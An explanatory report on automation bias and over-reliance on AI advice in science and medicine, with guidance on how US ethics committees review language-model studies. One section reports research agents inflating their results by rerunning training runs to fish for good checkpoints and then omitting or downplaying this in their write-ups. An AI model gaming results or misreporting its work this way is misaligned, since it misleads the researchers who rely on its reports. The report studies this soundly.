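Scientists hand over some decisions more readily than others. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring a new direction often ask ChatGPT what to investigate. When they develop a specific research question, they usually supply the question or idea themselves and ask ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. They also follow up more often on requests that require more scientific expertise. That is a sensible use of limited attention, but they may give very little to choices that look routine, such as how to handle blank answers.

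### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who looked at studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. Someone who checks a tool that is right 99 times out of 100 will rarely find an error, so it seems reasonable to move that attention to other work, but they may then miss the error when the tool is wrong.

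Language models also explain their recommendations in fluent, well-organised prose. People who write this way usually know the subject, but a model can write just as well when it is wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites evidence that people who receive long explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without examining their accuracy or logic. Fluency may also make automation bias worse than it was with older systems. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

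Checking also takes time. A model can produce a literature review or an analysis within moments, but *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that checking it may mean reading the original sources, reproducing a result or running an experiment. This takes just as long when the output is right. Better models can help with checking, but they also produce more material and take researchers into fields they know less well. Celik (2026), in *The Socratic PAUSE*, adds that researchers may feel they understand more than they do, so they may not notice that they lack the expertise to check. People also defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

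### Checking as the new bottleneck

Suppose an analysis takes eight hours to write and four to check. If a model cuts the writing to one hour, checking goes from a third of the total time to 80%.

Codreanu and colleagues found signs of this shift across science. The scientists they surveyed said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research, and also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from computational work to physical experiments and validation. They also report a tilt towards safer research questions. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

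These findings rely on scientists' own estimates, and a growing backlog is not itself a sign of over-reliance. A team can see which hypotheses it hasn't tested, but an unchecked analysis looks the same as a checked one, so a team that falls behind on checking can publish unchecked results without noticing.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures of how much people rely on advice, neither of which shows whether they were right to change their answers. The switch fraction is how often people change their answer to match the advice, and the weight of advice is how far they move towards it on a numerical scale.

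Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates in 2023 that do. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions. A person answers a question, sees the model's advice and answers again:

relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switches to the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = cases in which the person keeps the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was right and the advice was wrong

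Ideally, both rates would be 100%. A person who accepts all advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and a person who ignores all advice scores the reverse.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used both rates in a study of 46 physicians who work in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions (736 decisions in total). After answering each question, they saw the response from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and has a language model answer with citations. They rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

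The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered their answers with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Relative AI reliance, the share of cases in which they replaced a wrong answer after correct advice, was 64.3% (110 of 171). Relative self-reliance, the share in which they kept a right answer despite wrong advice, was 64.6% (31 of 48). So they were not simply deferring to the system, but they still gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where wrong advice contradicted it. Some of the improvement may have come from thinking about each question twice, because the study had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA.

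Relative self-reliance is hard to measure with precision because few decisions count towards it. The person must initially be right and the advice must be wrong. If people are right 70% of the time, the advice is wrong 10% of the time, and the two are unrelated, only 7 decisions in 100 qualify. With 48 such cases, Chanda and colleagues could only place the true rate between 51% and 78%.

Measuring either rate also requires people to answer before they see the advice. An assistant who corrects a model's labels normally sees each label straight away, so there is no first answer to record. The team can still measure how many wrong labels the assistant fails to correct.

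### What remains after review

Suppose a model labels 1,000 interview excerpts and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer reads them all and corrects 60% of the mistakes, which leaves 40 wrong labels, or 4%:

remaining error rate = model's error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

The team then switches to a model that makes half as many mistakes. The mistakes that remain are probably subtler, because the new model no longer makes the obvious ones. The reviewer also finds mistakes much less often and starts to skim. The table shows two possible outcomes.

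| | Older model | Newer model, reviewer catches 30% | Newer model, reviewer catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels before review | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Caught | 60 | 15 | 5 |
| Remaining | 40 | 35 | 45 |
| Share of errors undetected | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The newer model leaves fewer wrong labels in total unless the reviewer catches less than 20% of its mistakes. In both cases, though, the reviewer misses a larger share of mistakes than with the older model, so having a researcher review every label is a weaker safeguard than before. If the labels decide who gets a call about self-harm, the team can't justify using the newer model by citing a catch rate it measured with the older one.

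### Physicians who received wrong advice

The best experiments on automation bias come from medicine, where researchers can write cases with known answers and plant errors in the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The recommendations were error-free for half of the physicians, while for the other half they contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

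Graders scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

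This training did not prevent automation bias in the trial. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training reduced the bias. Because there was no group without a model, it also can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

Experience reduces over-reliance but does not prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

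| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures show how people respond to supposed AI advice in an experiment, and the review warns against applying them directly to practice. Other studies found smaller effects in the same direction. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a decision support system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They were somewhat more confident with the system on, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Their confidence did not vary with the system's accuracy, so asking staff how sure they are is a poor way to find errors.

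How serious the problem looks also depends on the denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a clinical threshold to agree with the advice. This corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560), but 57% of the switches (38 of 67) were for the worse. Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

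A very accurate system can do much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 observations and improved in more. Of those 32, 12 met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. This good result depends on the model staying as accurate in other hospitals as it was in the trial.

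### Why citations and explanations don't solve it

Developers often add citations or explanations so that users can judge the advice. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, citations seemed to help physicians accept good advice but also to make bad advice harder to resist. When CORA was right and the physician was wrong, physicians switched in 76.9% of the cases where they thought a citation supported CORA's answer and in 34.0% of the cases where they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician was right, physicians kept their answer in 34.8% of the cases where they thought a citation supported CORA's answer and in 92.0% of the cases where they thought none did.

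The second comparison covers only 48 decisions, 23 of them with apparent support. The researchers did not randomize the citations, so harder questions might partly explain the difference. But the physicians had read and rated each cited passage before they changed their minds, which is more than most people do with a reference. Chanda and colleagues think the passages were often on the right topic but did not establish the answer. A researcher who reads an AI-written literature summary with a reference after every sentence is in a similar position.

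Explanations have mixed effects on reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations slightly improved appropriate reliance overall but did not help people recognise wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference small enough to be chance.

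### Remedies

A common proposal is to make people answer before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two other designs that interrupt quick acceptance, such as making people wait. Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people rated the most effective ones lowest. Evidence from physicians is less encouraging. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources whether it gave the first or second opinion. The dermatology physicians and the pathologists also answered first, and many still gave up right answers.

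Answering first is still useful to a research team because it records what people thought without the model, which lets the team calculate both reliance rates. But answering first takes nearly as long as doing the work by hand, so most teams have time for it only on a random sample.

Case-by-case warnings also show promise. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three recommendations contained deliberate errors. The treatment group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, they also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal, both based on the average judgment of three other models. The treatment group scored 7.6 points higher than the control group, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

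The researchers tested the two parts of this intervention together, so we can't tell which one worked. The other models can also make the same mistake as ChatGPT, and a green light beside that mistake could make a physician trust it more.

For analysis code, the most practical remedy may be to show people what nobody has checked. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found that individual scientists mostly have to devise and run their own checks. It suggests that software could display whether the code ran, whether anyone compared the output with known values and whether anyone consulted an independent reference. A team can do this today with a checklist and a small set of test data with known correct results.

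### Losing the skills needed to check

That study of coding assistants also describes how experienced scientists judge a result by comparing it with what they expected from their knowledge of the data. A researcher who has never analysed such data by hand has no expectation to compare the result with, so over-reliance can make later results harder to check.

Studies have measured this loss directly, mostly outside research. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the tool was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. The tool was also an image system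 rather than a language model.

Randomised experiments have found that people can learn less when they have AI help. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey maths practice, some of them with GPT-4 (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). Pupils with a standard chatbot did 48% better in practice than pupils without one, but 17% worse in a later exam, when nobody had the chatbot. A version that gave hints written with teachers' input largely avoided the loss. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster at the task, and they scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without.

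These experiments lasted hours or weeks, so they don't show what happens to a doctoral student over four years. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* describes a related concern that trainees who see a model's answers come up with fewer hypotheses of their own. A team can reduce the risk with little extra work by having junior staff produce the human-labelled sample it needs anyway, which gives them practice and provides labels that don't depend on the model.

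### When agents make the decisions

An agent that runs a whole project makes hundreds of choices, and most people will see only its write-up. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested how far such write-ups can be trusted. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which two agents had to invent a technique for training language models. The benchmark was a technique that people had recently developed and that neither model had seen. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access.

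GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after adjustment for the extra time it needed, and Claude Fable 5's brought no real improvement. Both agents reported better results than their methods justified, because they had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. Both recognised in their logs that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

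An agent that runs a study's statistics can test many effects and report only those that look significant. If it runs ten independent tests of effects that don't exist, each with a 5% chance of looking significant, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. A reader who sees only that result can't tell that the agent ran the other tests. The research team therefore has to fix the main analysis in advance, keep the agent's full log and have a person count how many analyses the agent ran.

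Agents can also make poor decisions and still report them honestly. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. Researchers from the original teams graded the results like conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

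The agents started with ideas similar to those of the human researchers but abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both presented weak negative results as real findings and stopped with more than half their budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out fundamental problems, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents hid or misrepresented results.

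Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all of the failures. Developers have since released stronger models, but current ones still fall short on some research work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

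For an ethics committee, the agents' tendency to give up early may matter as much as their inflated results. Suppose an agent concludes from a small pilot that a counselling programme doesn't work, and the team drops the programme without checking that conclusion. Nothing false is published, but people may go without a programme that would have helped them.

### When researchers can't explain their own results

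Delegating work to AI can be a problem even when its answer is right. AI can now solve important open problems in mathematics and computer science, and a person can submit the solution without understanding it. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, introduced new rules for 2027 because of this. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* argues that people who do this probably couldn't answer questions about the result or identify the natural next steps.

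Authors and reviewers may both use language models. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires all listed authors to be human, to take responsibility for the submission and to disclose any substantive use of AI. Each author may appear on at most five papers. Every paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk, and allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

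STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years, despite the limit of five papers. The organisers describe the rules as experiments, and it is too early to know whether the videos work. Reviewers don't have to watch them. An author could also rehearse an explanation that a model wrote, so live questions would be a harder test.

A committee can easily apply the idea by asking the lead researcher to explain, without notes from a model, why the study excludes certain people and what result would change the team's mind. A researcher who chose the exclusions can answer in a minute.

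### When human review makes things worse

Critics of mandatory human review point out that people also reject good advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians with conventional resources only, and the difference was not significant. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources only. The physicians with access to GPT-4 therefore gained almost nothing from the better answers available to them.

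The dermatology study also supports the critics. Its physicians made more errors by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. They kept a wrong answer despite right advice in 61 cases and gave up a right answer after wrong advice in 17. Judging by the study's counts, always accepting CORA's answer would have raised their accuracy from 82.6% to about 87.5%.

Review can even add errors to a model's output. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of a model's mistakes but also wrongly changes 2% of its right labels. Review lowers the error rate only if:

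model's error rate × share of errors caught > (1 − model's error rate) × share of right labels wrongly changed

If the model gets 100 of 1,000 labels wrong, the reviewer removes 60 errors and adds 18, leaving 58. If it gets only 10 wrong, the reviewer removes 6 and adds about 20, leaving 24. When a reviewer fixes 60% of wrong labels and spoils 2% of correct ones, as here, review adds more errors than it removes if the model's error rate is below about 3.2%.

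This is a strong argument against having staff review every output of a very accurate model. But it depends on knowing the model's accuracy in the study's own population, which requires people to label a random sample. Average accuracy also treats all errors as equal, when changing one correct answer about a drug allergy to a wrong one can matter more than correcting several harmless errors. And the argument doesn't extend to choosing a research question or deciding whom to exclude, because those decisions have no answer key to show that the model is more accurate than people.

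For routine labels, a team can reasonably stop reviewing every label if a random sample shows that the model alone does better than the model with a reviewer. The team can spend the time it saves on audit samples and on the groups for which the model does worst. When an error could injure a participant, a person should still decide, and the team should test that person's performance as carefully as the model's.

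### Telling real oversight from a nominal human in the loop

"A human in the loop" can describe a clinician who reads each case and often disagrees with the model, or a research assistant who clicks "approve" 3,000 times a day. A reviewer can tell them apart by asking for details that a team with real oversight will already have.

| Question | Nominal oversight | Real oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | "The research team" | A named person who can do the task without the model |
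| What do they see? | The model's answer and its explanation | The original recording, text or record as well, with a first answer before the model's on a random sample |
| How long do they have? | Whatever time is left | A stated number of minutes per item, which the team has tried out |
| Can they overrule the model? | Only with a supervisor's approval | Yes, on their own authority, and the software records every change |
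| Who made the main decisions? | The agent's default settings | A named researcher, who recorded each choice and the alternatives before seeing the results |

Simple arithmetic often shows whether there is enough time to check. A research assistant with 20 hours to review 6,000 excerpts has 12 seconds for each, which may be enough for a one-line comment but not for a page of interview.

The record of changes can also help show whether a reviewer is checking the labels. If an audit sample suggests that 5% of the 6,000 labels are wrong, there are about 300 errors, and a reviewer who catches 60% of them would make about 180 corrections. A reviewer who made only four is almost certainly not reading the excerpts. A high number of changes doesn't prove good oversight either, because some may replace right labels with wrong ones.

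The most direct test is to plant errors and see whether staff catch them, as the physician trials did. A team could do it this way:

1. Collect wrong outputs that the model really produced, for example in the pilot, so that the planted errors look like real ones.
2. Mix about 50 of them into the normal work over several weeks. If half the items are wrong, as in the trials, staff will be more alert than usual. Add some right answers that look odd, to find out how often staff change those.
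3. Tell staff that the test will happen, but not when or on which items. The purpose is to test the procedure, so results should not count against individuals.
4. Count how many planted errors staff catch, separately for each kind of error. Then remove every planted item before the analysis.

If staff catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. Even if they catch all 50, they could still be missing up to about 6% of such errors. In a study where participants talk to the model directly, the team should run the test on copies of old conversations, so that no participant receives a planted error and no false alert delays the response to a real one.

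The protocol should state in advance what the team will do after a poor result. For example, if staff catch fewer than 70% of the planted errors, the team could halve each person's daily workload, recheck the items approved since the last test and repeat the test within two weeks. Committees that use models to read protocols can test their reviewers in the same way (see "How ethics committees review studies that use language models").

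## How ethics committees review studies that use language models

Checks such as planted errors take time, so many teams will run them only if someone asks. An ethics committee can ask about them before a study starts and withhold approval until it gets a good answer. But it reviews only the studies that its rules cover, and it can assess only the uses of a model that researchers disclose.

### Which studies a committee has to review

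The main US rules are in *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), from the Department of Health and Human Services. They are part of the Common Rule, a policy that many federal agencies share. It applies to research with human participants that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates.

Research here means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A clinic that tests a language model only to improve its own appointment letters is usually not doing research. However, it may be doing research if it plans to apply the lessons more widely, according to the MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025). The MRCT Center, which works on the ethics and regulation of clinical trials, developed the framework with WCG, a company that runs ethics committees.

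A study has human participants if researchers obtain information about living people by interacting with them or intervening in their lives, or if they obtain, use, analyse or generate private information about people they can readily identify. The word "generate" covers private information that a language model infers. For example, if a team uses a model to infer from clinic letters which named patients drink heavily, the team has generated private information about identifiable people, even if the letters never mention drinking.

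| Role of the model | Does this role involve human participants? |
|---|---|
| Assisting the researcher | Not by itself, but giving it participants' identifiable data raises privacy questions |
| Labelling or transcribing | Yes, if the team collected the material from people for the study, or if it is private and the team can identify them |
| Simulating participants | No, unless the descriptions contain identifiable private information about real people |
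| Talking to participants | Yes |
| Intervention under test | Yes, if the team tests it on people |

Removing names from an existing dataset can mean that the rule no longer covers it. But removing names now hides people's identities less reliably, because a model may be able to identify someone from a rare illness, a job and a home town. The MRCT Center suggests that committees also ask whether anyone could link the data back to a person. In August 2025, the University of Washington changed its interpretation of "human subject", so its committee now reviews some medical AI research on de-identified data that previously needed no review.

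### How closely the committee looks

Some low-risk research is exempt from most of the rule. One exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions", which must be brief, harmless and painless. Researchers must also have no reason to think participants will find them offensive or embarrassing. A ten-minute task with a scripted chatbot could qualify. But if a model writes the replies, the team doesn't know in advance what participants will read, so it needs test results to support a claim that the task is harmless.

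Other research can get expedited review if it poses no more than minimal risk and fits a category on a published list. The chair or a few experienced members do the review. They can approve the study or require changes, but only the full committee can refuse it. All remaining studies go to a meeting, where a majority of the members present must approve them.

The committee must review a study again at least once a year if the study went to a full meeting. Yearly review normally isn't required after expedited review, or once only data analysis remains. Labelling errors can therefore enter a study after the committee has stopped reviewing it. A team that decides at this stage to replace its human coders with a model must get approval first, but the committee will probably know about the change only if the team reports it.

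### The approval criteria

Section 46.111 of the rule lists what a committee must find before it approves a study. All four risks in this report fit under these criteria, even though the criteria don't mention AI.

| Criterion | Question about a language model | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The team minimises risks through sound research design | Has the team tested the complete system on the study's own topic? | Toxicity, hallucination |
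| Risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits and the importance of the knowledge | Will the model's errors leave a result worth the risk to participants? | Bias, hallucination, over-reliance |
| The selection of participants is equitable | Does the screening tool miss more eligible people in some groups? | Bias |
| Participants give informed consent, unless the committee waives it | Do they know what the model does, and are its answers about the study true? | Hallucination |
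| The team monitors data for participants' safety, where appropriate | Who reads the conversations, and do they have enough time? | Toxicity, over-reliance |
| The study protects privacy and confidentiality, where appropriate | Where do participants' words go, and who keeps them? | (Privacy) |
| Vulnerable participants have additional safeguards | How does the chatbot respond to a child, or to someone who cannot easily judge its advice? | Toxicity, over-reliance |

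Ethics committees have no separate criterion for over-reliance, so they could easily miss it. The University of Washington deals with this by listing over-reliance, misleading output and declining performance among the harms that a research plan must reduce.

The criterion on risks and benefits also includes the restriction mentioned earlier, that committees should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. The same restriction appears in the Justice Department's version of the Common Rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

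### Frameworks for reviewers

The MRCT Center's framework starts with seven questions:

1. Is the activity research under the federal definition?
2. Does it involve human participants?
3. What will the AI do in the study?
4. What does the protocol say about the AI's origin, intended use and validation?
5. Has the team analysed the risks?
6. Is the study exempt?
7. Does it involve more than minimal risk?

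Reviewers use question 3 to separate AI that is the intervention from AI that helps run the study. If the AI is the intervention, they go on to questions 4 to 7. Reviewers then ask further questions under six headings: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, representativeness and fairness, and informed consent. Under human agency, for example, they ask what training staff will get and how the team will protect human judgement in critical decisions.

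The framework has a separate checklist for AI that helps to run a study, covering validation, bias, data protection, accountability and human oversight. The MRCT Center notes that such uses "could fall out of the IRB's purview". This category is too broad, because it includes drafting a questionnaire, which staff can read before anyone uses it, but also answering participants' questions about the research and helping to recruit them. A false answer about withdrawing from the study can undermine a participant's consent before staff see it. A committee should also apply questions 4 to 7 when AI screens participants or interacts with them.

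*Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) bases the amount of scrutiny a study receives on how close the AI is to affecting people.

| Stage | What happens | What the committee examines |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training | The system learns from existing data, and nobody acts on its output | The source and quality of the data, consent, and whether the team claims too much |
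| 2. Validation | People test or rate the output but do not act on it | Accuracy, bias between groups, and measures that keep the output out of real decisions |
| 3. Real-world use | The output influences decisions about people | How people can overrule it, what participants know, monitoring, and a plan for switching it off |

Before stage 1, the team states what the system does, who will use it, in what setting, and which decisions it must not be used for. One example is a model that predicts suicide risk among high school pupils. Counsellors may use a score to offer discreet support, but the school may not use it for discipline or special education placement. A committee can review specific limits like these much more easily than a promise to use the model responsibly, because it can later check whether the school kept to them.

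The stages suit a system that a team builds itself. But a team that connects a commercial language model to a chat window and recruits participants starts at stage 3, perhaps before anyone has tested the model for that purpose. The committee should then ask for stage 2 evidence before enrolment, even though the model is already on the market.

Eto's separate risk tool is a quick reference for the same stages. A reviewer selects a stage and a type of risk and gets a list of possible problems, safeguards and questions to copy into a letter to the team. This helps reviewers who don't know what to ask, but they still need to understand the kind of evidence described in earlier sections to judge the answers.

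### Forms and local guidance

Several US universities have added their own questions. Northeastern University's *New Form* (2025) announces a pilot form on which researchers explain risks such as bias and hallucination, and how they will tell participants about the AI. Northeastern says the form doesn't change what it expects of a study. The form is meant to collect this information with the first submission so the committee doesn't have to ask for it later.

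Since May 2026, researchers at the University of Michigan have had to answer questions about AI in the main application for ethics review. The university's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* recommends that researchers use their protocols to justify the use of AI, explain how they will validate its output for the study's population, and state what will happen when the system makes an error.

Huang (2026), in *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research*, proposes a narrower test. Huang, a radiology researcher who has reviewed for Emory University's committee since 2016, presented it in August 2026 as a personal view, not official Emory policy. A problem with a model concerns the committee if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

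- Does it affect participants, for example their safety, privacy, eligibility or care?
- Could it change what the committee requires or decides?

A chatbot that gives participants unscripted advice about a cancer diagnosis meets both conditions, because a hallucination could harm someone and the committee could require human oversight or refuse approval. A fixed model that outlines tumours on old brain scans doesn't meet the first, because it has no effect on anyone's care. Huang considers its errors mainly a scientific matter.

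Interview transcription shows how much the approaches differ.

| Guidance | How it treats a tool that transcribes research interviews |
|---|---|
| MRCT Center | An administrative use that may fall outside the committee's remit, with a checklist |
| Northeastern | Researchers complete the AI form |
| Michigan | Researchers declare the tool if they use it to process research data |
| Washington (medical research) | Researchers complete an AI supplement, unless the university's health system has approved the tool for that purpose |
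| Huang | It matters if the recordings could expose participants, or if errors could affect their safety or care |

Huang's test is the best of these for deciding where reviewers should spend their time. It separates a false sentence that triggers a call about suicide from one that slightly changes a table of themes. But reviewers can't apply it to a tool that applicants haven't mentioned. A university therefore needs a short question that every applicant must answer, like Michigan's, and a stricter test for deciding which answers need more work.

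Teachers College, Columbia University follows a similar principle. AI use that involves neither people nor their data may not need committee oversight, but researchers have to describe it so that reviewers can decide.

All this guidance is American. The MRCT Center limits its framework to US law and says that reviewers should always consider local rules. The Common Rule also does not override foreign laws that give participants additional protection. A team that interviews people in Kenya or Germany can use the US questions to prepare, but completing a US form doesn't show that the study is lawful there.

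### When the committee needs an expert

A US committee has at least five members, including at least one scientist, one non-scientist and one person with no other connection to the institution. It may have no member who knows how language models fail. It can invite outside experts to help, but they can't vote.

Huang recommends involving a human expert on AI in four situations: when participants talk to a model that has no fixed script, when AI influences decisions about participants, when AI could affect them by acting on its own or reaching sensitive systems, and when the team will distribute a model that may reveal the identifiable data it was trained on. Retrospective analysis of de-identified data with a fixed model usually doesn't need an expert. The University of Washington generally consults AI experts for studies at stages 2 and 3.

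An ethics committee may need more than one expert to review a study. A computer scientist can judge whether a team tested its filter properly, but may not recognise a reply that would encourage someone with an eating disorder. A clinician may recognise that reply but be unable to judge the testing. For a chatbot study with vulnerable people, the committee could ask both to read the same 50 test conversations, along with someone who has lived with the condition.

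Huang argues that ethics committees generally shouldn't repeat a technical security review that the university's information security staff have already completed. Approval from those staff means that a service can handle the data safely, but not that its transcripts are accurate.

### What the committee can decide

If a committee refuses a study, it must give written reasons and let the researchers respond. University officials can block a study that the committee has approved, but they can't approve one that it has refused.

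Changes required by the committee work best when someone can check them, as with "Run the 200 test conversations again after every model update and send us the failures".

Model updates complicate review because a provider can change a model without the research team's agreement. Under the Common Rule, researchers need approval before they change a study, except to remove an apparent immediate hazard. A team can switch off a dangerous chatbot at once, but needs approval to replace it with a newer model. A protocol that names a model version should therefore state what the team will do if the provider withdraws that version.

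The rule also gives committees powers that suit such studies. They can require someone outside the team to confirm that nothing important in a project has changed. They can observe the consent process and the research, or have a third party do so. With a chatbot, that could mean sending it the same messages every month and comparing the replies. If a team breaks the committee's requirements, or participants suffer unexpected serious harm, the committee can suspend or end its approval.

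### How far the committee's concern should reach

Suppose a team uses a model to label 50,000 de-identified hospital letters and concludes that women with chest pain wait no longer for treatment than men, but the model missed many of the delays recorded in letters about women. The error doesn't harm the people whose letters are in the dataset, but it may lead hospitals to drop a programme that would have helped future patients.

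Huang's test leads to the narrow view that this is a problem for scientific review. There are good reasons for this view. Committees have limited time and often lack the expertise to judge a statistical analysis. Forecasts about how society will use a finding are also unreliable, and a committee that could refuse research because of them might block work that is merely unwelcome.

Supporters of a wider view reply that harm to people outside the study is just as real. Resnik and colleagues report that some researchers and bioethicists think the clause on long-range effects unnecessarily restricts committees' moral responsibilities. Research often affects whole communities, and they think committees can't ignore that in good conscience. Eto, Miller and colleagues also want committees to consider the people who will use a system, such as teachers who are expected to trust its output. The University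 of Washington's committee checks whether AI-driven decisions could unfairly exclude or disproportionately affect under-represented groups.

The clause also lets a committee count the importance of the knowledge as a reason to approve a study, but not the long-range harm of applying that knowledge as a reason against. For the chest pain study, a committee could count the benefit of informing hospital policy but not the harm of misinforming it.

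The narrow view is the better reading of the current US rule, but it lets committees do more than its supporters sometimes suggest. When participants bear a risk, the committee must judge whether the design is sound and whether the knowledge is important enough to justify that risk. If researchers interview 300 people about a sexual assault they experienced and code the accounts with an untested model, the participants may relive the assault for a worthless result. The committee can therefore ask for the model's error rates without predicting how the study will affect policy.

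Harm to groups is harder for ethics committees to address. A study that uses a language model to simulate blind people has no human participants, so it may never reach a committee, even if it portrays blind people very badly. Others then have to deal with the harms that committees don't review.

| Problem | Who can deal with it | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in a retrospective study | Co-authors, peer reviewers and journals | Journals see the work only after the team has finished it |
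| Harm to the group that a study describes | Funders, or a university review of effects on society | A study without such funding may get no review |
| Participants' data leaking from an outside service | The information security office | It doesn't assess whether the output is true |
| Harm after a hospital or school adopts the tool | That institution, and the regulator if the tool is a medical device | The tool may perform differently with new users |

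Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review is meant to address the second of these problems by having researchers consider risks to society before they receive certain funding. Eto, Miller and colleagues warn that the repeated exchanges it involves could slow research at institutions with fewer resources. A lighter version might apply only to studies that use a model to describe or stand in for a particular group, and could include a reviewer from that group.

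### Does review catch the problems?

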